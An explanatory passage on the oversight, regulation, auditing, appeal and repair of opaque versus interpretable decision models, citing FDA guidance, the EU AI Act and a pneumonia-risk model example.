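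According to National Law Review, clinicians should be able to review the software's methods, data sources, validation and limitations, along with information about the particular patient. This goes beyond a reason for one verdict but doesn't require a full account of the calculation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The same applies to monitors that have to act within seconds, because a clerk would have no time to read B's grounds.

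Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. Berz notes that Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules would probably not cover the dental practice's classifier, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring.

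None of these rules settles a disagreement between two monitors. The AI Act gives people the power to overrule a system but no test for when they should, and the US criteria determine how the FDA regulates software. Berz suggests procedures for disagreements, such as a second doctor's opinion or automatic referral to human review when the stakes are high. These take time, and a second doctor may be less accurate than the system.

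### Auditing, appeals and repair

A company that lets A decide every disagreement still needs reasons for other purposes, such as auditing, which aims to find faults that affect many cases. An auditor can take the time to train a readable model on A's data, or to examine a sample of payments that A cleared and B flagged. B's reasons are useful even if most of its flags are wrong, because several flags with the same reason may point to a type of fraud that A misses.

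Reasons also help people appeal. If the practice tells a supplier that it stopped a genuine payment because the account number differs from the one on file, the supplier knows what to correct. The supplier cannot respond to a score of 0.93 alone, although the practice can still recheck the order. People may also have a legal claim to an explanation. Berz notes that EU data protection law entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them.

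Good appeals can strengthen the case for following an accurate opaque monitor by making its false alarms less costly. If a quick appeal halves the cost of wrongly stopping the $1,180 payment, from $11.80 to $5.90, the cost ratio rises from 100 to 200. The practice should then stop the payment once the risk reaches 0.5%, instead of 0.99%. But it has to be careful about how much it reveals during an appeal, because a thief can appeal too and learn which check to satisfy next time.

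A readable model is often easier to repair. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool that lets people edit such models by hand. In a pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death jumped between the ages of 86 and 87, so the researchers smoothed the curve from 81 to 87. They also changed the asthma term to give asthmatic patients an average risk. They called this a conservative edit, since the true risk may be higher. They could not determine the true risk from the records, which did not show what would have happened to these patients without intensive care.

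Engineers can repair an opaque model too, once they know what is wrong. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to remove the asthma fault from a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. Repairing either model may slightly lower its accuracy on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. A hospital that chose between the original and repaired versions by test scores alone could restore the fault.
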